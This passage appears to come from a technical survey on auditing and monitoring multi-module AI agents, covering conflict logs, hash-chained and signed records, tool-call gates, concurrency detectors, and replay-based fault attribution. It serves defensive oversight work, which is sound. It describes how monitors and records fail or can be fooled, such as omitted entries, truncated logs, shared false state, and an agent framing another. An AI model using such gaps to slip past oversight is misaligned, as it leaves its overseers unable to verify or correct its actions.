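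Even a million-entry log of every command that reached a robot's motors, and the module that sent it, cannot show that the robot followed the rule "the safety module must never be overridden". The safety module might have issued 500 stop commands and won every time, or issued 501 and lost once to the navigation module. Both histories can produce exactly the same log, because the stop command that lost never reached the motors and the log records only the navigation command, as an ordinary entry.

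Recording the losing proposals removes that ambiguity, but the auditor needs more than that:

- Whether the safety module was on. Volvo's emergency braking could not lose a conflict in Tempe, because it was switched off. The record has to include when each module was active.
- Whether its command arrived. In Brooks's robot, a new message could erase an older one before a module had read it. The safety module should log what it sent, and the arbiter should separately log what it received.
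- What "overridden" means. Under weighted voting, the agent might do something that the safety module scored at −0.1 or at −1. The builder has to say which score counts as an override.

Auditors may also be unable to confirm compliance when a field is missing from only some entries. One entry can prove that the agent broke a "never" rule, but proving that it complied requires every entry. Suppose the software saved the losing proposals in only one conflict out of a thousand. The theorem would not apply, because the field isn't missing everywhere, but auditors still couldn't confirm compliance. Sampling causes the same problem. If there was only one override, a system that logs a random 10% of conflicts has a 90% chance of discarding it.

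All this applies only to rules that a program can check. A program cannot check the rule "the safety module must prevail when the risk is serious" until the builder defines a measure of risk, sets a threshold, and records the measurement with each conflict.

### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. The lowest is no protection, and the next is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. Outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the storage.

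A hash chain lets an auditor detect changes. A hash function converts any text into a short code, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's code covers its own contents and the code of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its code changes and no longer matches the one that entry 41 was built on. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code, so the auditor needs a copy of a recent code stored somewhere the forger can't reach. The copy also exposes a log that someone has cut short. Recalculating the chain alone can't detect this, because removing the last ten entries from a chain of 100 leaves a valid chain of 90. Ojewale and colleagues state that recalculation is enough, but they also suggest registering codes with an outside timestamping service as an optional extra, which would solve the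 problem.

The highest level is a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. The builder should keep the secret key away from the modules, because a module that has it can sign false entries. The signer also has to sign each entry when the agent writes it, because a signature added a month later can't show whether the entry changed during that month.

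A hash chain is itself shared state when parallel modules write to it. Two modules can both read the hash of entry 40 and both write an entry 41, which splits the chain or loses an entry. If a single logging program adds all the entries, the chain stays intact, but it orders entries by when they arrived. Alternatively, each module can keep its own signed chain, with vector clocks to show how the chains relate.

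Few agents so far keep records that reveal tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, found little reporting of such records. The Aegis gate, which the next section describes, is an exception because it chains and signs its records.

### What a signed record leaves open

A signature protects the entries the software wrote, but it can't show whether the software left any out. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded, and they suggest marking when each phase begins and ends. To make gaps in the record of a conflict visible, the software can number each module's proposals. If the record contains proposals 211 and 213 but not 212, an auditor knows to look for the missing one. A proposal that bypassed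 the numbering would still go unnoticed.

A module's explanation of its own decision may also be wrong. Suppose the builder asks the refund module why it gave way, and it answers that the fraud alert was convincing. The signature proves only that the module gave this reason. The real cause might be that its request timed out, or that another module had rewritten its prompt to be more cautious. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation names the input that changed the decision.

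Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between what influenced an action and what justifies it. A false memory, for example, can influence an action without justifying it. A model's explanation of its action may give a good justification but omit what influenced it. The explanation therefore belongs in its own field, as another of the module's outputs, and the software should fill in the cause from the messages and data the module received. Rerunning the decision with one of those inputs changed is a better test of that input's influence, and a later section explains how.

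### Privacy, storage and what to leave out

The versions of data that modules read are often the most sensitive part of a conflict record, because they can lead to customers' messages, medical notes or camera images. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, logging hashes or redacted summaries, and storing the full text separately under stricter access. They also want the log to record who consults it.

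Removing a customer's message from the chain would break the chain. If the text is stored separately and the chain contains only its hash, the builder can delete the text and the chain remains valid. However, hashing a short or predictable text, such as a date of birth, gives little privacy, because anyone who can guess the possible contents can hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing, and keeping that value with the text, prevents this.

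Deletion also limits later audits. Once the text is deleted, an auditor can confirm that a given copy is genuine but can't find out what the module read unless someone supplies one. Nian and colleagues leave open which methods can protect privacy while preserving enough detail for an audit.

Conflict records take up little space compared with prompts. An agent that records one conflict a second, at 2 KB per record, produces about 170 MB of records a day. If the same agent has 20 modules that each send a 50 KB prompt to a model every ten seconds, the prompts total about 8.6 GB a day. Much of that text is repeated, so the software can store each version of the standing instructions once and refer to it by its hash. Event-sourced agents, which a later section covers, need more storage because they keep enough to rebuild their whole state.

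Builders can usually leave out a model's internal calculations, and can shorten long runs of identical commands that no other module contested. They can often delete raw camera images after a set period if the record keeps what the vision module reported. The record should keep losing proposals, even though they led to no action, and every command from a module that a "never" rule protects.

### Tracing standards and the law

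OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how to record the creation and use of an agent. It requires the name of the operation and the model's provider, and calls for the agent's name, identifier and version when they are available. It also recommends recording settings such as temperature.

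Software that follows the convention omits the instructions and messages that a model received unless the builder turns them on, so a default trace can't show what a module had read. The convention predefines operations such as calling a model, running a tool, retrieving data and invoking an agent, but not deciding between competing proposals. A builder who wants to record the rule, the priorities and the losing proposal has to add custom fields.

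The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that as of 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. As Ojewale and colleagues summarise it, providers must build in automatic logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated as intended and met its obligations.

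The record-keeping duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force by late July 2026, postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the law was still a proposal, lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the duties affected.

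Article 12 describes the events to log by their purpose, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It does not mention decisions between modules, but a regulator could argue that it covers some of them. If a lending agent approves a loan despite a warning from its fraud module, the warning is plainly relevant to whether the system operated as intended. A provider that logged only the approval would have difficulty showing that the system did so.

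## Monitoring conflicts while the modules run

An auditor with a complete record can establish a month later that a lending agent approved a loan despite its fraud module's warning. A monitor that receives the warning in time can hold the approval before any money moves, but it has less evidence than the auditor. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, distinguishes audits that read the whole record of a run from monitors that must act on the part recorded so far. In the canary case, a monitor acting at 6.1 seconds, when agent B copied the bad image, would not have had a record of agent A's repair, which came two seconds later.

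A builder can place a monitor at the point where actions leave the agent, on the stream of events the modules produce, or in a module that watches the others.

### A gate where actions leave the agent

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate called Aegis that checks each tool call before it runs. Software inside the agent intercepts the call and waits for the gate's decision. The gate works in three stages:

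1. It extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
2. It compares that text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a destructive command hidden in a database query.
3. It checks the call against the builder's own rules.

The gate then allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks those that break a rule, and holds high-risk ones until a person decides. It adds each decision to a signed record.

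In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers compiled from known techniques. It raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the second or more that a language model usually takes to respond. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable gate.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but its true miss rate for attacks of the same kinds could still be as high as about 6%, and the test doesn't show how well it would block other kinds. All six false alarms were database queries that used OR legitimately, so an agent that often writes such queries could have a much higher false alarm rate. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's developers, concede that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

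None of these tests involved a conflict between modules. In the earlier refund example, neither "pay the customer $120" nor "hold all payments" resembles an attack. Aegis judges each call by its own content, and its developers leave risks that spread from one agent to another for future work. To catch a conflict, a gate would also need:

- the module that sent the call, and its priority
- the call's footprint
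- the versions of the data that the module relied on
- other modules' recent and waiting calls that touch the same things

Other gates have some of these features. *Governed MCP* (2026) assigns agents to four trust tiers and gives each tool a minimum tier, which determines who may use a tool but not which of two permitted modules prevails. *ToolGuardian* (2026) works out a tool's effects from its description, source code and trial runs, and its rules can cover combinations of tools. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts a tool's system calls and network requests as it runs, which can reveal effects missing from a declared footprint. *AgentTrust* (2026) looks for seven multi-step attack sequences, but its test sets score one action at a time, so they can't measure how much this helps.

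A gate that checked data versions could have caught the conflict in the canary case at 8.2 seconds. It would have passed B's call at 6.1 seconds, because geo's image was still the one B had read. But when A sent its repair, the list of services A relied on was out of date, and the gate could have returned the call with the new list.

*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a gate that stores its verdicts and reuses them when the same call comes up again. This suits guarding against attacks, but a gate has to check for conflicts afresh each time, because whether a call conflicts depends on what other modules have done since the last check.

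Holding a call for approval also causes problems when modules run in parallel. Aegis pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a reviewer, which would also stop a module that listens for danger. If the gate paused only the module that sent the call, the others could keep changing the data. If a value changes at random once a minute on average, it has a more than 99% chance of changing during a five-minute wait, so the gate would have to check the call again after approval.

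Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. If an agent has twenty modules that each send one request every ten seconds, they send 120 a minute, so ordinary traffic could use up the limit and block an urgent request. Separate limits for each module would avoid this.

A gate can compare only the calls it has received. The refund and the hold came 6 milliseconds apart, so if the gate releases the refund at once, the hold may arrive too late to stop it. For payments, the builder could add a short delay or require the gate to query the fraud module first.

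### Detectors on the stream of events

A monitor can also compare what different modules have done. Khan built detectors that check a log of completed operations for the four anomalies described earlier: stale-generation, phantom-tool, causal-cascade and tool-effect reordering. The stale-generation detector, for example, checks pairs of operations by different agents for a value that one agent read and the other changed before the first agent wrote.

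Khan proved that the detectors are sound (every alarm corresponds to something in the log that matches the definition) and complete (if the log contains a match, the detector raises an alarm).

The proof covers a broader definition of causal-cascade, because an ordinary log may not show which operations the system cancelled. The detector flags any read of a value that no surviving write in the log produced. This catches work based on a cancelled booking, but it also flags a module that reads a trip date someone entered before the log began. Logging the starting values as writes removes those false alarms.

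Because the detectors read completed operations, an alarm comes after the write. A live monitor could often warn earlier if it also tracked operations in progress:

| Anomaly | Earliest clear warning | What the monitor can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stale-generation | Another module changes a value that a working module has read | The outdated write |
| Phantom-tool | A module calls a tool that is no longer in the registry | The call |
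| Causal-cascade | The system cancels an operation that others relied on | Any dependent action that hasn't yet taken effect |
| Tool-effect reordering | A later effect happens before an earlier one | Only the effects still to come |

Tracking current operations also requires fewer comparisons. A log of 1,000 operations contains almost a million ordered pairs, but a live monitor only has to compare each new write with what the running modules have read.

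The proof covers only the events in the log, so it doesn't show what a model would have done with the current value. A single rerun with that value would settle whether the stale read mattered only if the model always gave the same output for the same input. Real models' outputs vary, so the rerun might differ by chance, and the builder needs many reruns to estimate how often the current value changes the decision.

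An alarm can therefore be correct but unimportant. In one of Khan's sessions, the planner changed the opening of a task from "Plan and execute" to "Continue executing" after an executor had read it. The detector correctly flagged a stale read, though the new wording may have made no difference. Of the 143 alarms in the edit-review sessions, only the reviewer's 43 mattered to a decision, so a monitor that stopped the agent at every alarm would have stopped it unnecessarily 100 times.

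A run without alarms doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the modules may read and write in a different order next time.

Khan suggests estimating how likely each alarm is to matter, based on the module's role, and acting only on alarms whose estimate is above some threshold. The proof doesn't cover these estimates. A builder should measure them on the agent's own tasks, because the editor's 100 harmless alarms came from a task in which the editor didn't depend on the value it had read.

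### Simple warning signals

Some harmful conflicts match none of the four definitions. A safety module could lose every vote even though each decision followed the rules. The builder can look for such patterns by counting outcomes across many decisions.

Monitoring starts with counting how often one module overrides another. Comparing each module's rate with its own past rate is more informative than using a fixed threshold, which works badly because the normal rate depends on the model. In Khan's trial with supervisors that could retract plans, an alarm set at 30% would have gone off for Llama 3.2 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same task.

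If an item keeps returning to an earlier value, two modules may be undoing each other's work. The monitor can detect this by comparing each new value with the one the item had before the other module's last change. This check misses two modules that each set their number to half of the other's, because the values keep shrinking and never return. To catch that loop, the monitor would have to count how many times the modules respond to each other without new input from outside. A limit on total calls per minute won't catch them if they take turns and each response takes ten seconds, because together they make only six calls a minute.

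A module that never wins may be doing useless work, or the other modules may be blocking something important. The reviewer in Khan's protected edit-review sessions was such a module. A losing streak is more alarming in a module that usually wins more often. If conflicts are independent, a module that usually wins 30% of them has about a 3% chance of losing ten in a row, while one that usually wins 5% has about a 60% chance.

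These counts are possible only if the event stream includes losing proposals. The monitor should also flag any module that has stopped making proposals, because it will have no losses to count.

### A module that watches the others

A language-model module can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a robot that apologises while making a cheerful gesture. ALTER3's reporting module, which Maruyama and colleagues built to assess the state of the whole system, could in principle do this.

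The reporting module's weakness is that it relies on the same memory as the modules it monitors. If the memory cleaner deletes a visitor's request to stop waving, the reporting module may not flag an error when the robot waves. Nian and colleagues mention a similar fault in agents that serve several users through shared state. These agents can apply material meant for one user to another, even without an attacker. A monitor that relies on the same state may not flag the result.

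A monitor can lose much of its benefit if it relies on the same false information as the modules it checks. Suppose the modules make a mistake in 5% of their actions and the monitor misses one mistake in ten, whatever the cause. Mistakes then get past the monitor in 0.5% of actions. If half the mistakes instead come from false records that the monitor also relies on, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so mistakes get past it in 2.75% of actions.

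The monitoring module needs some evidence that the other modules can't change, such as the gate's log or a separate sensor. The monitor's reports should stay out of the memory it checks, or it may later treat its own conclusion as new evidence. It may also help to run the monitor on a different language model from the modules it checks, since two copies of one model are likely to misread the same text in the same way.

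The builder also has to decide what a warning does. *ElephantBroker* distinguishes between advice in a model's prompt, which the model is expected to follow, and a check that rejects a call before it runs. A monitoring module that can only write reports can provide advice but can't reject a call.

### Showing people which behaviour is in control

A person can monitor an agent too, but watching its behaviour is often not enough. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson write in *Robot transparency* that even designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing by observing them.

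In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested whether a live display helps people watching a robot. Their small tracked robot searched for people. A single planner chose among six ranked drives, including detecting a human, avoiding obstacles and roaming. The sleep drive, which saved battery power, started with a very low priority that rose until the robot slept. Someone watching a motionless robot could not easily tell whether it was asleep or had stopped to protect its motors.

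The display showed the drives and highlighted the active parts of the plan as the robot moved. In the first experiment, people watched a five-minute video online, with or without the display. The researchers had matched the two groups for characteristics such as gender and programming experience. In the second, adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, with the display switched on for some periods and off for others. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and the researchers scored their answers for accuracy:

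| Experiment | Participants | Mean score without display (of 6) | Mean score with display (of 6) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 |
| In person | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |

The display nearly doubled the scores in both experiments. For the video, the marker did not know which group each person was in. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, found a comparable improvement when a robot spoke its choices aloud. Speech would suit places where nobody can look at a screen.

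Many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. Some participants with science or technology degrees guessed that it was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours. People's confidence was also an unreliable guide to their understanding. In the video experiment, those who saw the display gave much more accurate explanations, but about the same share said they understood the robot's objective (74% with the display, 68% without).

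These results support showing people which behaviour is active, but they come from a robot with one planner and six drives. Nobody tested whether viewers could spot a conflict or stop the robot in time. An agent like ALTER3 has more than twenty modules, many of which produce free text, so a display would have to omit most of that text. To help people monitor conflicts, the display should at least show the rejected proposal next to the chosen one.

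### Is a monitor that can block a hidden controller?

One objection is that a monitor able to block actions, or gate, reintroduces a central controller. If centralisation depends on where a command becomes final, an agent with a gate is centralised, because no command takes effect until the gate releases it. A gate can also determine what the agent does by blocking the alternatives. If a robot can turn left, turn right or stop, and the gate blocks both turns, the robot can only stop.

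Vetoing differs from directing because a controller decides what every module does and when, while a gate only refuses what a module has already proposed. In *AgentBouncer*, a refused operation fails with a permission error, and the software adds an explanation to the tool's output. The agent then decides what to try next.

This is convincing for a gate that rarely blocks anything, but less convincing the more the gate does. When *AgentTrust* blocks a call, it suggests a safer alternative, and if the module nearly always accepts the suggestion, it works like an instruction. Aegis's hold determines when an action happens, which is part of what a controller does. A monitor can also direct an agent without a veto, as ALTER3's reporting module does by influencing the other modules' prompts.

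A builder can judge whether a monitor has become a controller by measuring the share of the agent's actions that it blocks, delays or replaces. At 1%, the modules are still running the agent, but at 60% the monitor is a controller and the builder should test it as one.

A gate that almost never blocks calls is still a single point of failure, so the builder has to decide in advance what happens to calls when the gate crashes. Payments should wait until it recovers. A robot's stop command should go through anyway, and is safer on a path that bypasses the gate. Brooks similarly let no other module suppress the one that halted his robot.

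## Replaying a run and finding the cause

Some failures will get past the tests and the monitors. An investigator can then work through five steps:

1. Secure the record. Copy the logs, prompts and memory before anyone restarts the agent, and pause any module that deletes memories or rewrites prompts.
2. Rebuild the order of events from the versions each module read and from logical clocks, if the agent kept them.
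3. Replay the run up to a point before the failure, with recorded model and tool responses in place of new ones.
4. Change one thing, such as a value that a module read or the order of two steps.
5. Let the run continue, and compare the result with a replay in which nothing changed.

The canary case, in which agent B copied geo's bad image before agent A repaired it, can serve as the incident.

### Content and order

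A full record of a run includes its content, which is what each model and tool received and returned, and the order in which those exchanges happened. If an agent does one thing at a time, its log gives both. When modules run in parallel, each module's log shows the order of its own exchanges but not when they happened relative to those of other modules.

In the canary case, content alone partly determines the order of the steps. A's list didn't include the canary, so A made the list before B created the canary. B read the bad image, so B read it before A's repair. Only four of the six possible orders of the four main steps fit both facts, and they are the four that end with a bad canary.

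The investigator could therefore explain the failure from the content, but couldn't tell which check would have prevented it. In the measured run, checking that A's list was still current would have caught the fault. If A had made its repairs before B created the canary, A's list would have passed that check, and only a check on the image B had read would have helped.

The content of entries is even less informative when modules write without reading. In the earlier example, where a budget module and a shopping module set different spending limits, the two entries don't show which limit applied when a purchase went through. The order of steps alone isn't enough either, since a list of steps with exact times wouldn't show which image B had read.

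### Rebuilding the state from a log

Most agents write a log alongside their work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which derives the agent's whole state from its log. The log is append-only, and the software computes the current state by applying the logged events in order. This state is a graph of objects, such as companies and claims, and the relations between them.

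Each module in ActiveGraph registers a pattern, such as a claim that addresses an unanswered question, and runs when a change to the graph matches it. The module's actions become new events, which may trigger other modules, but modules never call one another. Nakajima compares this design to the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a timestamp, the name of whatever produced it, and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. An investigator can follow these pointers from a result back to the original goal. In the worked example, an investigator can trace a claim about a company's revenue back to the module that created it and the model request behind it. The claim also links to the document and evidence that support it.

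That example researched three companies and wrote a memo on each. It used 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and produced 671 events, 93 objects and 76 relations. No orchestration code set the order of steps. Stored recordings supplied all the model and tool responses, so anyone who repeats the example gets an identical log. The example shows that the mechanism works, but not how the modules would behave with live models. Nakajima reports no gain in task accuracy.

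ActiveGraph can replay a log in two modes. In permissive mode, the default, it re-emits the logged events and calls a model only when a request has changed, for example because someone edited a prompt. In strict mode, it runs the modules again with the recorded responses, compares each new event with the logged one, and stops with an error at the first difference. This exposes modules that break the rules replay depends on, such as by reading the clock directly.

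A successful strict replay shows that the software can reproduce that log. A new run may still differ, because live models may return different responses to the same request.

To test a change, the investigator can branch the run at any event. If the change is at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The software then lists the objects and relations that differ between the two branches.

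This design has some gaps when modules run in parallel. Nakajima does not settle how to order events from several simultaneous writers. The causal pointer records only the event that triggered a module, so an investigator has to check the logged prompt for everything else a language-model module read. ActiveGraph also looks up a recorded tool response by the tool's name and arguments. In the canary run, A looked at the cluster at the start and again at the end. If both calls had the same arguments, their different responses would share one key, and Nakajima gives no rule for choosing between them.

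### Matching the recorded order

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which avoids this by matching each request on its position in the run as well as its content. SymTrace intercepts requests to models and tools, records the responses, and builds a graph of which events depended on which.

The graph isn't enough to reconstruct a concurrent run, because it allows any order in which causes come before their effects. In the canary case, A's listing and B's first read don't depend on each other, so the graph allows either to come first. SymTrace therefore stores the observed order separately.

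To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and compares each request with the next entry in the record. If the position and content match, the agent gets the recorded response. If not, SymTrace stops the replay and reports the first divergence, without searching ahead for a matching entry. At the step the investigator wants to change, SymTrace makes the change and runs everything from there on live.

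SymTrace checks the order of requests during a replay but doesn't enforce it, because the agents' own scheduler still controls when requests are sent. If two modules send their requests in the opposite order from the original run, the replay stops. Stopping is better than continuing with the wrong history, but an investigator replaying a free-running agent might need many attempts, or a scheduler that holds each request until its turn. The experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because all three test systems coordinated their agents, through conversation, a set workflow or a central orchestrator.

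Recorded responses also don't recreate changes in the outside world. Suppose an investigator replays the canary run on a fresh copy of the cluster up to A's repair and then lets A continue live. B has received the recorded reply that its canary exists, but the copy contains no canary, so A's final check finds nothing wrong and the failure seems to have disappeared. To avoid this, the investigator has to restore the cluster as it was at that moment or repeat the earlier writes on the copy.

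### Checking the replay against the original

A snapshot can omit something that matters even when every run restored from it agrees. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from a test environment where tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed policy in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

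The snapshot had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. All five copies agreed because they started from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the right position, every state matched the original run. They would have missed the problem if they had only compared the copies with one another or compared final scores, which never differed. If parallel modules share a random stream, a replay also has to reproduce the order in which they draw from it.

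Before changing anything, an investigator should replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original step by step. Exact replay may be impossible with hosted models, in which case Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend running both the changed and the unchanged continuation many times and comparing the two sets of results.

The investigator also has to decide whether to change what a module was shown or what actually happened. Showing B a repaired image while the cluster still runs the bad one creates a situation that could not have occurred. To find out what would have happened if A had repaired geo sooner, the investigator has to go back to a point before B's read and change both the cluster and the value B reads.

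### Repairing a run or resampling it

A run that succeeds after a change may have succeeded by chance. Luan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 536 failures from 600 runs of web tasks. Restarting a failed task from the beginning, up to three times and without guidance, produced an accepted answer for 6.90% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer lowered this to 4.29%, and adding a critic lowered it to 3.73%.

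An accepted answer didn't always mean a rerun had fixed the problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30% from general patterns, and the evaluator accepted it. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

Their own method looks for a step with a visible symptom, such as repeating an action that has already failed. It replays the run to that step, adds an instruction aimed at the symptom, and continues the run live from there. This repaired 20.15% of the failures with a single attempt. Replaying to a random step without a diagnosis repaired 3.73%, so replay alone doesn't explain the improvement. The study tested the choice of step and the instruction together, so it can't show which mattered more.

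Replay also made failures easier to reproduce. The original failure recurred in 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of full reruns. In 71% of cases, SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded steps, so little of the run was held fixed. When it could reuse at least nine steps, replay reproduced the failure more often than a full rerun by about 26 percentage points.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses partial replay to test a proposed fix. Recorded responses stand in for part of the run while the changed code runs live. In one incident, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Sending the recorded order through a new limit showed that the limit would have blocked it.

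Chronicle's tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents, but each incident had only three sequential steps. The software doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel. It counts how often each named step occurs but doesn't check the order of steps with different names, so it could accept a replay in which A's repair and B's creation of the canary happened in reverse order. It is therefore more useful for testing a fix inside one module than a fix for a conflict between modules.

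### Removing one action at a time

To test whether an action caused a failure, an investigator can remove it, rerun everything that followed, and compare the results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event *e* on the result *U* as

Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(the run) − *U*(the run without *e*)

In the canary case, suppose the failure is a breach of the rule that the canary must run the same image as geo. The steps of the run predict these results:

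| Change to the run | Geo's image | Canary's image | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good | Bad | Yes |
| Remove B's creation of the canary | Good | No canary | No |
| Remove A's repair | Bad | Bad | No |
| B reads geo's image after A's repair | Good | Good | No |
| A lists the services after B creates the canary | Good | Good | No |

Removing either agent's write prevents the breach, so both writes are causes. But neither write was wrong given what the agent had read. A repaired every faulty service on its list, and B copied the image that geo was running. A later read by either agent would also have prevented the breach. The fault lies in the combination of the two agents' actions and the lack of any rule about their order, so blaming only one module would be arbitrary.

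The answer also depends on how the investigator defines the failure. If the failure is that the canary runs a bad image, removing A's repair doesn't prevent it, so of the two writes, only B's counts as a cause.

Removing one action at a time can also miss causes. Suppose two modules each command a robot's gripper to open, and the robot drops a cup. The cup still falls if the investigator removes either command, so neither module appears to be the cause. The investigator can find the cause only by removing both commands together.

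*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide responsibility among actions that interact. A Shapley value is the difference an action makes to the outcome, averaged over every order in which the actions could be added. Each canary write gets 1/2 because it makes a difference only when added second, and each gripper command gets 1/2 because it makes a difference only when added first. Since the values are the same in both cases, they can't show whether removing one action would have been enough to prevent the outcome.

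Chance complicates all of these tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) labels a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success, so trying more replacements makes a lucky success more likely. Luan and colleagues found a 3.73% success rate for random steps. If an irrelevant change succeeded at that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 32% chance of at least one success. *Causal Agent Replay* instead compares how often each outcome occurs with and without the change.

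*CARE* (2026) describes a procedure for customer-service agents in which the investigator replays a run and, where feasible, changes the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this can't isolate a cause, the investigator keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label. Incident reports on parallel modules should allow the same label, because investigators will otherwise feel pressed to name a single cause.

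### How often current methods find the right step

Rerunning is slow and sometimes impossible, so many methods look for the cause by reading the transcript. Benchmarks score them against a label for the decisive step, usually the earliest error that led to the failure. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the decisive one. It had these results in November 2026:

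| Benchmark | Failures | Origin of the failures | Decisive step ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | Researchers injected an error | 88.50% |
| CatchBench, using complete records | 126 | Natural | 37.46% |
| TraceElephant | 218 | Natural | 27.06% |

Part of the difference may arise because injected errors leave recognisable patterns in the text. With the content words hidden, the program still found 86.75% of the decisive steps on Who&When Pro, so it needs little information about the task. It also did much worse on agent frameworks absent from its training data, where its overall accuracy was 49.03%, no better than always naming the last step (49.38%).

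It does better at narrowing the search. On CatchBench, the labelled step was among its top three in 77.78% of cases, compared with 34.60% for a random ranking. But the runs average only about nine steps, so a list of three covers about a third of a typical run.

General-purpose language models aren't reliable at this either. *ReCast* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by having them judge each run one step at a time. They found the step that caused the failure in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the part of the Who&When or TraceElephant benchmark.

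Parallel work makes transcripts harder to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that when a transcript is in time order, many unrelated steps can separate a request from its result. Its method starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and any numbers or identifiers that recur. A language model then reads the connected steps together. In the main tests, this beat the most accurate alternative by 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, but it removed only a small part of the error.

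The labels are uncertain too. In the dataset that Luan and colleagues built, three annotators with software experience chose the same step in only 73.88% of failures. A benchmark that accepts only one agent as the cause would also penalize an investigator who named both agents in the canary case.

Counting labels can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in one agent-safety benchmark arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled task pairs delivered their attack that way, so the count mostly reflected the benchmark's design.

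### Grading responsibility with Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a method that can hold several agents responsible, or none. It requires each agent to sign its messages, cite the earlier messages it acted on, and state the effect it intends. The investigator defines the bad outcome as a condition on the recorded state, and Audita then works as follows:

1. It sets aside commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as one that a safety lock blocked.
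2. It looks for the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the outcome. Sometimes it has to hold other actions fixed, as they really happened, for the effect to appear.
3. It grades each set and reruns the incident without those actions. If the risk of the outcome doesn't fall by a preset amount, it drops the set.
4. It checks whether each agent broke any of the duties that the builder registered for it.

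For a set *X* of removed actions and a set *W* of actions held fixed, the grade is

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where |*X*| and |*W*| are the numbers of actions in each set. An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest grade of any set that contains one of its actions, so the degrees need not add up to 1. In the canary case, removing either write is enough to prevent the breach, and each agent gets 1. In the gripper example, both commands have to go, so each module gets 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, these grades distinguish the two cases.

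A missing action can also be a cause, such as a stop command that a supervisor should have sent. Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it both contributed to the outcome and broke a duty. If the canary agents had no duties beyond their own tasks, both would be involved and neither would be culpable. If the builder had given A a duty to leave nothing running on the bad image, A would be culpable on the same facts. When Du and Chen varied only the duties, the culpability finding changed in 69.8% of cases, so the choice of duties matters as much as the causal analysis.

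Separating cause from culpability also protects agents from being framed. A malicious agent can frame another by adopting a policy of doing harm only when the other agent sends it a message. The innocent sender then becomes a true cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of a similar kind, the framed agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

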